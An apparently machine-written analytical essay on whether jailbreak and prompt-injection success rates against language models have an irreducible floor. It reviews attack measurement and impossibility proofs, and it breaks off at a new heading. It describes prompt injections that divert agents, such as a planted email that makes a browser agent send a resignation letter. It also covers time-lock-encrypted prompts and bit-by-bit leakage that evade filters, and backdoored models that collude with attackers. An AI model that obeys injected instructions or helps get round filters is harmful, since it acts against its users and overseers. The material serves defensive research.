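# Whether adversarial attack success on language models has an irreducible nonzero floor

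## What an irreducible floor would mean

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests and usually add filters that screen inputs and outputs. People still get past these defences with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats a system's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

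In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats this text as an instruction. More is at stake when the model can also act. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the user asked the company's browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found a planted email in the inbox and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

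The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of these weaknesses to one fact of design: a language model does not receive data and instructions through separate channels. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page all arrive as one stream. (NIST calls the hidden-instruction attack "indirect prompt injection"; OpenAI drops the adjective.)

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that prompt injection success rates fell over 2025, though skilled attackers with 10 attempts still got through about half the time. Whether such rates can keep falling towards zero or must level off above it depends on what they measure.

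### What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate is the share of attacks, under a stated budget and judging rule, that make a model do what it should refuse. To compute it, a tester takes n harmful requests, collects up to K responses to each, and has a judge (a person or another model) mark every response as a success or a failure. The usual formula is

ASR = (number of requests with at least one successful response) / n.

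An "attack" in this sense is everything the attacker tries against one goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because readers take it to mean the fraction of individual attempts that succeed.

The measured success rate of attacks on the same model can vary widely with the number of answers collected and the method of judging them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under all three of their automatic judges. With 100 answers per request at ordinary settings, it was 100% under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a larger language model that graded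 the content. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

An attack success rate is meaningful only alongside its judge, its budget and its threat model, which states what the attacker may do, see and spend. Some attackers can type to the model directly, while others can only plant a web page. The automated attacker that OpenAI built to test its browser agent reads the agent's private reasoning, which the company hides from outsiders, so its results describe a stronger opponent than most real ones. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed rate depends on the model, the way of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

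The attack budget is the number of attempts, the amount of computation or the hours that an attacker may use. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% counted a request as broken if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% was based on a single response. If an attack succeeds on 1% of tries, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%, so the gap is little evidence of which method is better.

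An attacker's budget can be measured in attempts, computation or money. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of three kinds of attack on ten models, argues against fixed query limits because the computation that different attacks need can vary by orders of magnitude. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of a break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures are 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The research organisation FAR.AI measures in dollars. In its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two of four leading models held and two broke for under $300 each. Converting between these two scales requires knowing what an attempt costs and how much a second attempt adds to the chance of a break.

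### A function of two efforts

Let A(b, d) be the attack success rate at attacker budget b and defence effort d, under a fixed threat model and judge. Defence effort covers training, filtering and extra computation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured something very close to this function by varying both the attacker's resources and the model's reasoning time.

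Much of d goes into adversarial training, that is, training a model on attacks made against it so that it learns to resist them. Ordinary training adjusts a model f to make its average error on examples small. Adversarial training first alters each example in whichever permitted way hurts the model most, and then minimises the error on the altered version:

minimise over f: E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ],

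where x is an input, y the right answer, L the error and T the set of permitted alterations. The weak point is T. For language, nobody can list in advance every rewording that an attacker might try, and Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks and attackers discover new ones.

A rate floor is a positive limit of A(b, d) as d grows without bound while b stays fixed:

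F(b) = lim (d → ∞) A(b, d), with F(b) > 0.

The definition requires two conditions. First, the defended model must remain useful, since a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but no value. Second, A must describe the strongest attack possible within the budget. Testing with weaker attacks gives only a lower bound on A, so results against an adaptive attack (one designed or adjusted against the particular defence it faces) are better evidence than results against a list of old prompts.

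Existence results and success under an unlimited budget are both easy to mistake for a rate floor. An existence result proves that at least one successful attack exists, however hard it is to find. The main proof that prompts can elicit any behaviour remaining in a model is of this type. It holds for every d but puts no lower limit on A(b, d), because finding the attack may take more than any budget b of practical interest. Success under an unlimited budget is a different limit, in which b grows while d stays fixed. An attacker may be certain to succeed eventually against every defence and still nearly always fail within a working week.

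A measurement floor is a positive measured success rate caused by judging errors or unclear cases. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as successes, even a perfect model will always show a 2% attack success rate. Unclear cases have a similar effect. On requests about illicit acts, Zaremba and colleagues reported that the attacker often found a phrasing that made it unclear whether an answer violated policy. In some such settings, attack success did not decline as the model reasoned for longer. Even human graders often disagreed about those answers.

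Measurement can also fail in the other direction, by making a small rate look like zero. Kaur calculates that a test of 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77 times as likely if a model fails once in 1,000 prompts as if it fails once in 2,000, so such a result barely helps distinguish the two rates. Many published rates of zero could therefore be consistent with a floor of one in 1,000.

Finally, a rate in slow decay keeps falling towards zero, but so slowly that it can look flat. If A were 1/log₁₀(d), cutting it from 10% to 5% would mean raising d from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰. Such a curve has no floor, though a defender with a finite budget might not care about the distinction.

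### An attacker who always wins, and less and less often

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1/d. Then

A(b, d) = 1 − (1 − 1/d)^b.

If d is fixed and b grows, A tends to 1, so an attacker with unlimited attempts wins however strong the defence. If b is fixed at 100 and d grows, A falls from about 63% at d = 100 to about 1% at d = 10,000, and tends to zero. "An attack always exists" and "success tends to zero" are therefore both true of this system, and people who cite one against the other are not disagreeing about it.

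Changing each attempt's success probability to 1/d + 0.001 creates a floor of 0.001, as if one attempt in a thousand exploited something that no amount of defence repairs.

| Defence effort d | Success in 100 attempts, no floor | Success in 100 attempts, with floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

At d = 100 the two systems are almost indistinguishable, so a tester who stopped there would learn nothing about the limit. A clear difference appears only after the defender has put in a lot of effort.

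This works only if the attacker's budget is held fixed. If the budget grows in step with the defence in the system without a floor, so that b = d, the success rate settles at about 63% as both increase. A benchmark that gives its attackers more attempts or better tools each year could therefore show a plateau even when there is no rate floor. The stronger defence still makes the attacker do more work, since each success takes d attempts on average.

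The example also depends on attempts being independent. If the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, the success rate over b attempts is at most b times the single-attempt rate, so if the single-attempt rate tends to zero, the rate at every fixed budget does too. An attacker who learns can exceed that bound. Suppose a system's refusals leak a password that bypasses the filter. Longer passwords push the success rate of a first guess towards zero, but the second attempt always works. Real attackers do learn. OpenAI's automated attacker tests a candidate injection on a simulated copy of the agent, studies the outcome, and revises several times before committing to an attack. A low single-attempt rate is good news, but it does not by itself show that the rate is low at b = 100.

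### What a defender would do differently

An operator might tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts. In the system without a floor, d = 100,000 meets that target, and the operator can decide whether the protection is worth it. In the system with the floor, no value of d meets the target because the success rate stays at 9.5% or above, and beyond a certain point increasing d further is wasteful.

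The operator can still act on b. Holding the attacker to a single attempt brings the rate in the second system down to little more than 0.1%. David C's advice on monitoring can also limit attempts, since attackers will probably have to refine an attack, and an operator who notices failed tool calls may catch them early. The operator can also reduce the damage. David C passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party, so that software reading email from strangers cannot use powerful tools. Where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests it may not be a good use for a language model.

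These measures are reasonable even if there is no floor. A floor would change how much an operator should rely on the next round of training, and whether it can depend on a plan that works only when the attack success rate is near zero.

### Two expectations

Those who expect some attacks always to succeed point to the architecture of language models. David C argues that a language model only predicts the next token and has no inherent distinction between data and instruction, so every defence must add that distinction, and an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports the same view from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, the software-security organisation, who called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within generative AI architecture. Earlier work on image classifiers gives this view some support, because progress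 there also plateaued. Zaremba and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said in 2024 that the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere".

Those who expect the rate to keep falling point to later results. When Zaremba and colleagues gave two early reasoning models more time to think, with no adversarial training for the tasks, the success rate of many attacks tended to zero, "with important exceptions". *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesises that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training. If so, different kinds of defence reinforce each other, and a less robust model gains little from thinking longer.

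OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and in the same passage that it was optimistic about continuing to reduce the risk and raise the cost of exploitation. These claims are compatible, as the 1/d system shows. David C's claim that the problem may never be "totally mitigated" also doesn't imply a rate floor, although it is often read that way.

The remaining dispute is about how the effort needed to find a new attack changes as defenders fix the old ones. If each new successful attack takes about as much effort to find as the last, then there is a floor at some fixed level of effort. If the effort grows without limit, there is no floor, and an attacker limited to 100 attempts will eventually fail.

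## Proofs that a trained model can always be prompted into bad behaviour

Training can make a bad behaviour rare without removing it, and the right prompt may still bring it back. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) and calculated how long the prompt has to be. Their proof is the main existence result mentioned in the previous section.

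The Behavior Expectation Bounds framework gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one behaviour at a time, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would produce.

### The model as a mixture

Wolf and colleagues write the probability that a model gives to a stretch of text as a weighted sum:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

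The proof treats a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋, which has weight α before any prompt, and a well-behaved component P₊. The rationale is that a model learns from many sources of text, some civil and some vicious, and ends up with a blend of them. The model behaves as if one component were picked at random at the start, according to the weights, and then generated the whole text. Training a model to refuse lowers α.

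The distinguishability β sets a minimum difference between the components. After a prompt of any length sampled from P₋, the next sentence sampled from P₋ must, on average, have a natural log-probability under P₋ that exceeds its natural log-probability under P₊ by more than β. The ill-behaved component's average score must be at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.

Theorem 1 then holds for every α above zero. For any small ε, there is a prompt of

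(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the average score of the whole model, and not just of P₋, is below γ + ε.

### How a prompt shifts the odds

The proof is Bayesian updating. Imagine a reader who sees the text so far and has to guess which component wrote it. The odds on P₋ start at α/(1 − α), and the prompt s multiplies them:

odds on P₋ after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

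Conditioning the mixture on the prompt makes the model's next sentence follow P₋ with exactly the weight these odds give. When an attacker samples the prompt from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio grows by more than β per sentence on average. At least one prompt of k sentences must match or exceed this average, so it multiplies the odds by at least e^(βk).

If β = 1, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds become even after about 14 sentences if α is one in a million, and after about 28 if α is one in a trillion. Making the bad component a million times rarer therefore adds about 14 sentences to the attacker's prompt. The other terms in the bound cover the sentences needed to go from even odds to near certainty. With ε = 0.1, the full bound is 18 sentences for the larger α and 32 for the smaller. For the odds to become even only after 1,000 sentences, α would have to be about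 10⁻⁴³⁴.

### Standing instructions, conversations and picking the best answer

Developers often place a fixed instruction ahead of the user's text, telling the model to behave well. Wolf and colleagues prove that this buys a finite amount of protection, in proportion to the instruction's length. An instruction of |s₀| sentences adds at most

(β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

sentences to the attacker's prompt. Here β′ is an upper limit on how strongly a good sentence counts in favour of P₊, σ² limits how much that evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Their estimates for one behaviour were β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50. With δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence instruction would cost the attacker up to about 20 more sentences.

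Conversations also help the defender somewhat. The model's earlier replies are part of the text it conditions on, so a refusal in the first turn is evidence for P₊ in the second. The user has to outweigh those replies, and the total text they need grows roughly in proportion to what the model has written.

In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n answers and delivers the one that a scoring function ranks highest. If the scoring function never ranks a bad answer above a good one, the developer delivers a bad answer only when all n come from P₋. The attacker can offset this by adding (log n)/β sentences to the prompt, which is 7 sentences when n = 1,000 and β = 1. If the attacker cannot lengthen the prompt, best-of-n selection can greatly reduce the risk. A prompt that gives P₋ a weight of 90% would produce a bad answer 90% of the time with one sample, but about 0.003% of the time with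 100.

### Tests on Llama 2

There is no natural way to extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built a stand-in. They took Llama 2 13B chat, an open model that Meta had trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned a copy on statements showing the bad side of a behaviour, such as agreeableness or hostility to immigration. They then sampled prompts from the bad copy and fed them to the original chat model one sentence at a time.

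As the prompts grew, the chat model's predictions converged on those of the bad copy. A line fitted to the first three sentences put the turning point, log(1/α)/β, at about three sentences. The researchers also sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten prompts, classified them by hand, and found that they turned bad at about that length. A standing instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimates of α ranged from about 1 in 66 million to 1 in 11 trillion, and those of β from 5 to 20.

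Wolf and colleagues ran the same test on the base model, which had no refusal training. It began to give bad replies after a single sentence, but its β was about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture from this that training a model to refuse lowers α and raises β. If so, the higher β could more than offset the lower α. For example, if training cut α from one in a million to one in a trillion but raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from 14 sentences to 6.

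These tests support the mechanism on a small scale. The behaviours tested were attitudes, which are much easier to bring out than instructions for a weapon, and the researchers judged only the first sentence of each reply. The values of α and β describe a stand-in, so they are rough estimates even for this model.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The paper's abstract extends the result to any behaviour with "a finite probability of being exhibited", but the theorem requires more than that. For example, a model might produce a bad sentence with probability one in a million at every step, whatever came before. It can misbehave, but the probability of a long run of bad sentences shrinks so fast that no persistently bad component can have a positive weight α. Even after a prompt of a thousand bad sentences, its next sentence is bad only one time in a million. A positive α therefore requires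 bad text to make further bad text more likely.

I think the argument depends mostly on whether a model trained to refuse works like the mixture or like the model with independent slips, which is an empirical question.

The Llama tests gave mixed results. When the researchers put the bad statements in one format, the chat model followed them into bad behaviour. In another format it kept resisting, and its predictions stayed about 20 away from those of the bad copy on the logarithmic scale. Wolf and colleagues used this resisting model as their example of P₊, but by their own estimates of α and β, two sentences should have been enough to make it behave badly.

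A plausible reason for the difference is that the odds formula depends on the probability the model gives to the user's own words, whereas refusal training mostly shapes the reply to a given prompt. Adversarial training that pairs long hostile prompts with refusals can weaken the link between bad text in the prompt and bad text in the reply. The theorem does not show how far such training would generalise to prompts unlike those in the training set.

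Wolf and colleagues show that a suitable prompt exists even without a persistent β, as long as the evidence per sentence shrinks more slowly than one over the prompt's length. A similar conclusion holds without any assumption about β. Since P is at least αP₋ for every text, the logarithm of P₋/P can never exceed log(1/α), which is 13.8 when α is one in a million. Over 1,000 sentences, that averages less than 0.014 per sentence, so at some point the model must predict the next sentence almost exactly as P₋ does. The value of β affects only how soon this happens.

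The prompt must also fit into the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. Thirty sentences fit easily, so this limit protects a model only if α is extremely small. A developer might try to make α that small by removing the behaviour from the training data.

### Success at a fixed prompt length

Suppose every sentence contributes exactly β = 1. The weight of the ill-behaved component, which is roughly the chance of a bad next sentence, is then as follows.

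| Sentences in the prompt | α = 1 in a million | α = 1 in a billion | α = 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.11% | 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 57% | 0.13% |
| 28 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 59% |

In any column, the attack succeeds once the prompt is long enough, and this is the result the theorem concerns. A floor on the success rate would have to appear along the rows, where success instead falls towards zero as α shrinks. There would be a floor only if α stopped falling at some level however much effort the defender put into training, or if β rose fast enough to cancel the gain from a smaller α. Wolf and colleagues prove nothing about how α depends on training effort.

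Beyond proving that a working prompt exists, they prove that most prompts sampled from P₋ work once they are long enough. With β = 20, σ² = 50 and the smallest α they estimated, five sentences suffice for at least 90% of samples. An attacker who can imitate the ill-behaved component well therefore hardly has to search. Against that attacker, a low α protects the model only if it makes the required prompt longer than the system accepts.

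### Counting safe and harmful answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They split a prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker may change only the query. For a given concept, the model spreads its probability over a finite list of n possible answers, some harmful and some safe. A jailbreak is a query that raises the total probability of the harmful answers to at least a small threshold p.

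They assume that alignment leaves the harmful answers on the list, and that the attacker can shift the model's distribution over answers by a distance of up to ε. Their theorem, which they title "Jailbreak is unavoidable", puts the probability that a jailbreak exists at

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a_ε))

or more. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ(a_ε) approximates the share of all possible distributions over answers that are harmful or within the attacker's reach of being so. It approaches 1 as ε grows or as harmful answers come to outnumber safe ones. The factor γₛ (unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' γ) measures how tightly the alignment process packs its models into the remaining safe region, compared with scattering them evenly.

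This probability is the chance that an alignment process yields a model with at least one working jailbreak for the concept. It is taken over the models the process could produce, so it differs from an attack success rate, which is measured over attempts.

The bound also gives no information when alignment works well. Suppose a list has 1,001 answers, 101 of them harmful, and a safe model must give the harmful ones less than p = 5% of the probability in total. Less than a billionth of all possible distributions meet this limit, so a process that scattered its models evenly would almost never produce a safe one. But if alignment moves 90% of the probability onto a refusal and scales everything else down to a tenth, the harmful answers typically have about 1% in total. Since the space has 1,000 dimensions, the scaling packs the models about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more densely than an even scattering,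 and the lower bound drops far below zero. An attacker who can shift the distribution only slightly will then fail. The result therefore depends heavily on ε, which Su and colleagues assume rather than derive.

Su and colleagues also used the framework to change a training method. Preference training normally penalises a model for drifting away from a reference model, which helps to preserve harmful answers because the reference model gives them some probability. Su and colleagues added a safety reminder to harmful prompts when computing the reference model's answers. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate across a plain request and ten kinds of attack fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. On 100 requests from another set, AdvBench, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. The score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. These attack success rates are high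 and come from a small open model, so there is plenty of room for improvement, and one reduction is not enough to show where a limit lies.

### One network, two exact requirements

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) examines the network's internal representations. A model turns a prompt into a grid of numbers, so we can picture a harmful prompt as a point and its jailbroken version as another point some distance away. Refusal-escape directions are small movements from the harmful point that push the model from refusing towards answering, while its internal representation of the request as harmful stays the same. A perfectly aligned model would have no such directions.

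Chen and colleagues trace these directions to individual operations in the network. Some contributions come from fixed parts of the architecture, such as the steps that rescale the numbers between layers. The trainable parts, attention and the feed-forward layers, have to cancel them. So the trainable parts must compute one specific function near harmful prompts and whatever produces useful answers near harmless ones.

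The theorem is that a network's trainable parts cannot exactly match one function near harmful prompts and a different function near harmless ones. It relies on the network being real-analytic, which means roughly that a power series describes it around every point. Two real-analytic functions that agree on any open patch of a connected region, however small, agree everywhere in that region. So if the trainable parts exactly match the first function near harmful prompts, they also match it near harmless prompts, where they should compute something else.

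A proof that a model cannot match a target exactly does not by itself rule out coming arbitrarily close. For example, no real-analytic function equals exactly 0 between 0 and 1 and exactly 1 between 2 and 3, but the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 1.5))) gets as close as anyone likes as k increases. With k = 20, its error in both intervals is at most about 1 in 22,000, and with k = 40 about 1 in 500 million. If k stood for defence effort, more effort could push the error below any positive level, though never to zero.

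Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may be enough for a defence to suppress these directions below a useful threshold rather than eliminate them exactly. They do not prove that the two required functions differ in every real model. The theorem also applies only where the network is smooth, so it does not cover a harmful and a harmless prompt on opposite sides of a hard switch, such as a router that sends an input to one of several sub-networks. Nor does it cover a separate filter that blocks the request.

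Their experiments covered five open models and five attack methods, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each pairing of model and attack. Refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the local shift from refusing to answering. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers defined the "harmful meaning" of each prompt as a single direction among many thousands, so almost any movement would lie mostly outside it. They also did not compare these jailbreaks with failed attacks, and they list that comparison as future work.

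How difficult approximate robustness is to achieve remains an open question. In the S-curve example, the two intervals are a distance of 1 apart. If the gap were a hundredth as wide, the curve would have to be a hundred times steeper to keep the same error, and if the intervals touched, no continuous function could achieve that error. The difficulty for a language model therefore depends on how far the requests it should refuse are from the ones it should answer, which Chen and colleagues do not measure.

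## Proofs that no filter or rulebook catches every attack

Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover the filters that developers place around a model. These filters, the policies behind them and the monitoring around them are together called guardrails. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that systems with filters "can never be completely safe". The proofs behind such headlines are narrower, and they differ in what they assume about the filter, the model and the attacker.

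### A theorem from Gödel

In June 2026 NIST announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, under which any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

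The proof starts with an operator's policy and the set Γ of all prompts that the policy blocks as unacceptable. If prompts can have any length, Γ is infinite. A finite Γ would have a longest prompt, but putting a harmless sentence in front of that prompt would produce a longer one that also belongs in Γ.

Next comes a checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Vassilev uses the form that Gregory Chaitin gave to Gödel's theorem in 1974, in which the statements concern the lengths of computer programs. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, the statement is:

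"every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits."

Many such statements are true. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, all but finitely many of its prompts have no program that short.

Yet once n is large, no checker can confirm any of these statements. If one could, a program could go through every prompt in Γ and every possible proof, in order of length, and print the first x for which the checker accepts the statement. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the program has about 10,015 bits. It would print a prompt that the checker had confirmed no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a statement about any prompt in Γ, although infinitely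 many of them are true.

Real models accept prompts of limited length, which makes Γ finite, and Vassilev treats this case separately. If every prompt in Γ has a program of at most n bits that prints it, the statement is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied here because the checker accepts no proof. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm, so a false one does not satisfy it. If some prompt in Γ has no program that short, the search argument works as before. A context window of a million tokens leaves plenty of room to choose such an n, so the slip matters little for large models.

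### From an unprovable statement to an attack

Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy", but this does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the shortest program that prints x, and a guardrail does not need that length to determine whether x belongs in Γ. In the proof, x comes from Γ, so the policy already blocks it.

Suppose an operator forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb" and allows all others. Γ is infinite and the theorem applies, so for large n no checker can confirm that any particular prompt in Γ lacks a short program. A filter that searches for the word still catches every forbidden prompt and allows every other one. The proof itself relies on being able to recognise the prompts in Γ, since its search program has to go through them.

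Vassilev introduces the checker with the example statement that x is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable, but the statement the proof produces is about program length. The proof would come much closer to its conclusion if it produced a true statement of the first kind that no checker could confirm.

The theorem also holds for a guardrail that blocks every prompt and so lets no attack through. Any proof that guardrails must fail therefore has to require that they let legitimate requests pass, which Vassilev's proof does not. Adding this requirement would not be enough, since the word filter meets it. The proof would also have to show why harmful prompts are harder to recognise than prompts containing a given word.

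Vassilev criticises earlier impossibility results, including Wolf and colleagues' proof, for their strong assumptions, and offers a theorem that assumes only that AI systems perform computation. This generality is also a weakness, because the assumption holds for the word filter as well.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if a model could output any string, an exact guard exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly determine in finite time whether any given string is forbidden. A ban on a specific word meets this condition, but a ban on helping someone build a weapon may not, depending on how the policy defines help.

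NIST's practical advice holds despite the gap in the proof. It recommends red teams that look for new attacks before adversaries find them, continuous updates to the guardrails, and operations that limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev points out that attackers can't use the proof to construct attacks, and hopes that defenders can make finding new ones take more resources than attackers have.

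### Judging what an output means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines the difficulty that the word filter avoids. The paper distinguishes syntactic rules, which a program can check by looking for patterns in the text, from semantic rules about what the text means, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts.

The first argument uses a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. Under this theorem, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models write code, so this limit applies to a filter that must judge what the code would do.

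*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, running the program for a million steps revealed nothing wrong.

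Rice's theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers. They therefore prove a second result for outputs of limited length, which rests on two assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as an encryption, to its own output.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after such a transformation if the person who receives it can undo it.

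A semantic filter on outputs must therefore permit either everything or nothing. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A filter that checks only the output cannot rule out that the user knows how to reverse the transformation, so it must forbid the permitted text too.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which forbids a text if someone with the right key could read forbidden content in it. Under that assumption, even the answer "yes" might stand for a weapon recipe. But a transformation that turns one particular recipe into "yes" has to contain the recipe, so a user who can reverse it already has the recipe and learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues note that a practical attacker would need a transformation that works without knowing the output in advance. General encryption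 meets this condition, but its output looks like nonsense, and an operator could refuse to deliver such text, though this would block some legitimate uses. The strict result also does not cover filters that examine the prompt and the output together.

Their third argument also applies to syntactic filters. A user can ask for harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, whose individual functions can each be ordinary code. A filter that checks one text at a time never checks the assembled result. In the extreme case, if the filter permits even two different answers, a model that follows instructions perfectly could reveal any forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations. The attacker's work grows only in proportion to the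 length of the text, though an operator could notice 8,000 unusual conversations.

This attack also requires the attacker to know how to combine the model's answers. Someone who gets only the letters of the alphabet from a model gains nothing, because they must already know a recipe to spell it out. Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk has to be assessed case by case, and they recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring.

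### Instructions behind a time lock

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) contains the result that Quanta reported. It considers a powerful, untrusted model and a filter that runs significantly faster than the model. It also assumes a varied supply of innocent prompts, which the filter must accept with high probability. Vassilev's theorem lacks this usefulness requirement.

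Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve, even for a solver with many computers working in parallel. The best-known version, from 1996, asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes. A solver who does not know the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to shrink the exponent first. If n has 2,048 bits and t is a billion, making the puzzle takes a few thousand multiplications, and solving it takes a billion.

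The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, so that the puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. A language generator normally uses random bits to choose each next word. If the attacker gives it these bits instead, it writes a prompt that looks just like its innocent ones. A specially built model can recover the bits from the prompt, solve the puzzle, and carry out the instruction. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

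The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that any model now in use is one of them. A model would be vulnerable in this way only if it had learned this elaborate decoding procedure. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be "contrived", but they argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses become real ones. They cite a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that many had considered a theoretical edge case until a thief used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

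A more important limit is that the altered model, after decoding the instruction, passes it to the original model and returns that model's answer. If the original model would refuse the instruction when a user typed it openly, the altered model refuses it too. The theorem therefore rules out relying on a filter to guard a compliant model, but leaves open how well a filter works alongside training to refuse. Ball and colleagues similarly argue that developers cannot achieve safety by adding filters outside the model.

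The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is also questionable. An operator might run a model alongside an equally capable filter because they don't completely trust either, and pay roughly twice as much for computation, though Ball and colleagues argue that the operator could use such a filter instead of the model. Two further theorems remove the assumption by letting the model cooperate with the attacker, through either a secret key they share or a public key that belongs to the model. No filter that runs in polynomial time, which covers every practical one, can then recognise the attacker's prompts. This would matter if someone had planted a back door in the model during training.

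Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They define harm by an oracle, an idealised judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult. The oracle finds the harm in an answer by solving a puzzle far too hard for either. This definition could fit a business plan whose damage appears only after a company carries it out, but it fits jailbreaks poorly, because a filter can also read any recipe that a person can read and follow.

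Some defences rewrite the prompt instead of rejecting it. Ball and colleagues show that these can also fail, assuming there are watermarks (hidden statistical marks in text) that survive the rewriting, though they say that fully provable watermarks of this kind are still out of reach. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) identifies limits on wrapper defences that keep the model useful and are continuous, meaning that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the result. It warns against concluding that defence is futile.

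### The price in refused requests

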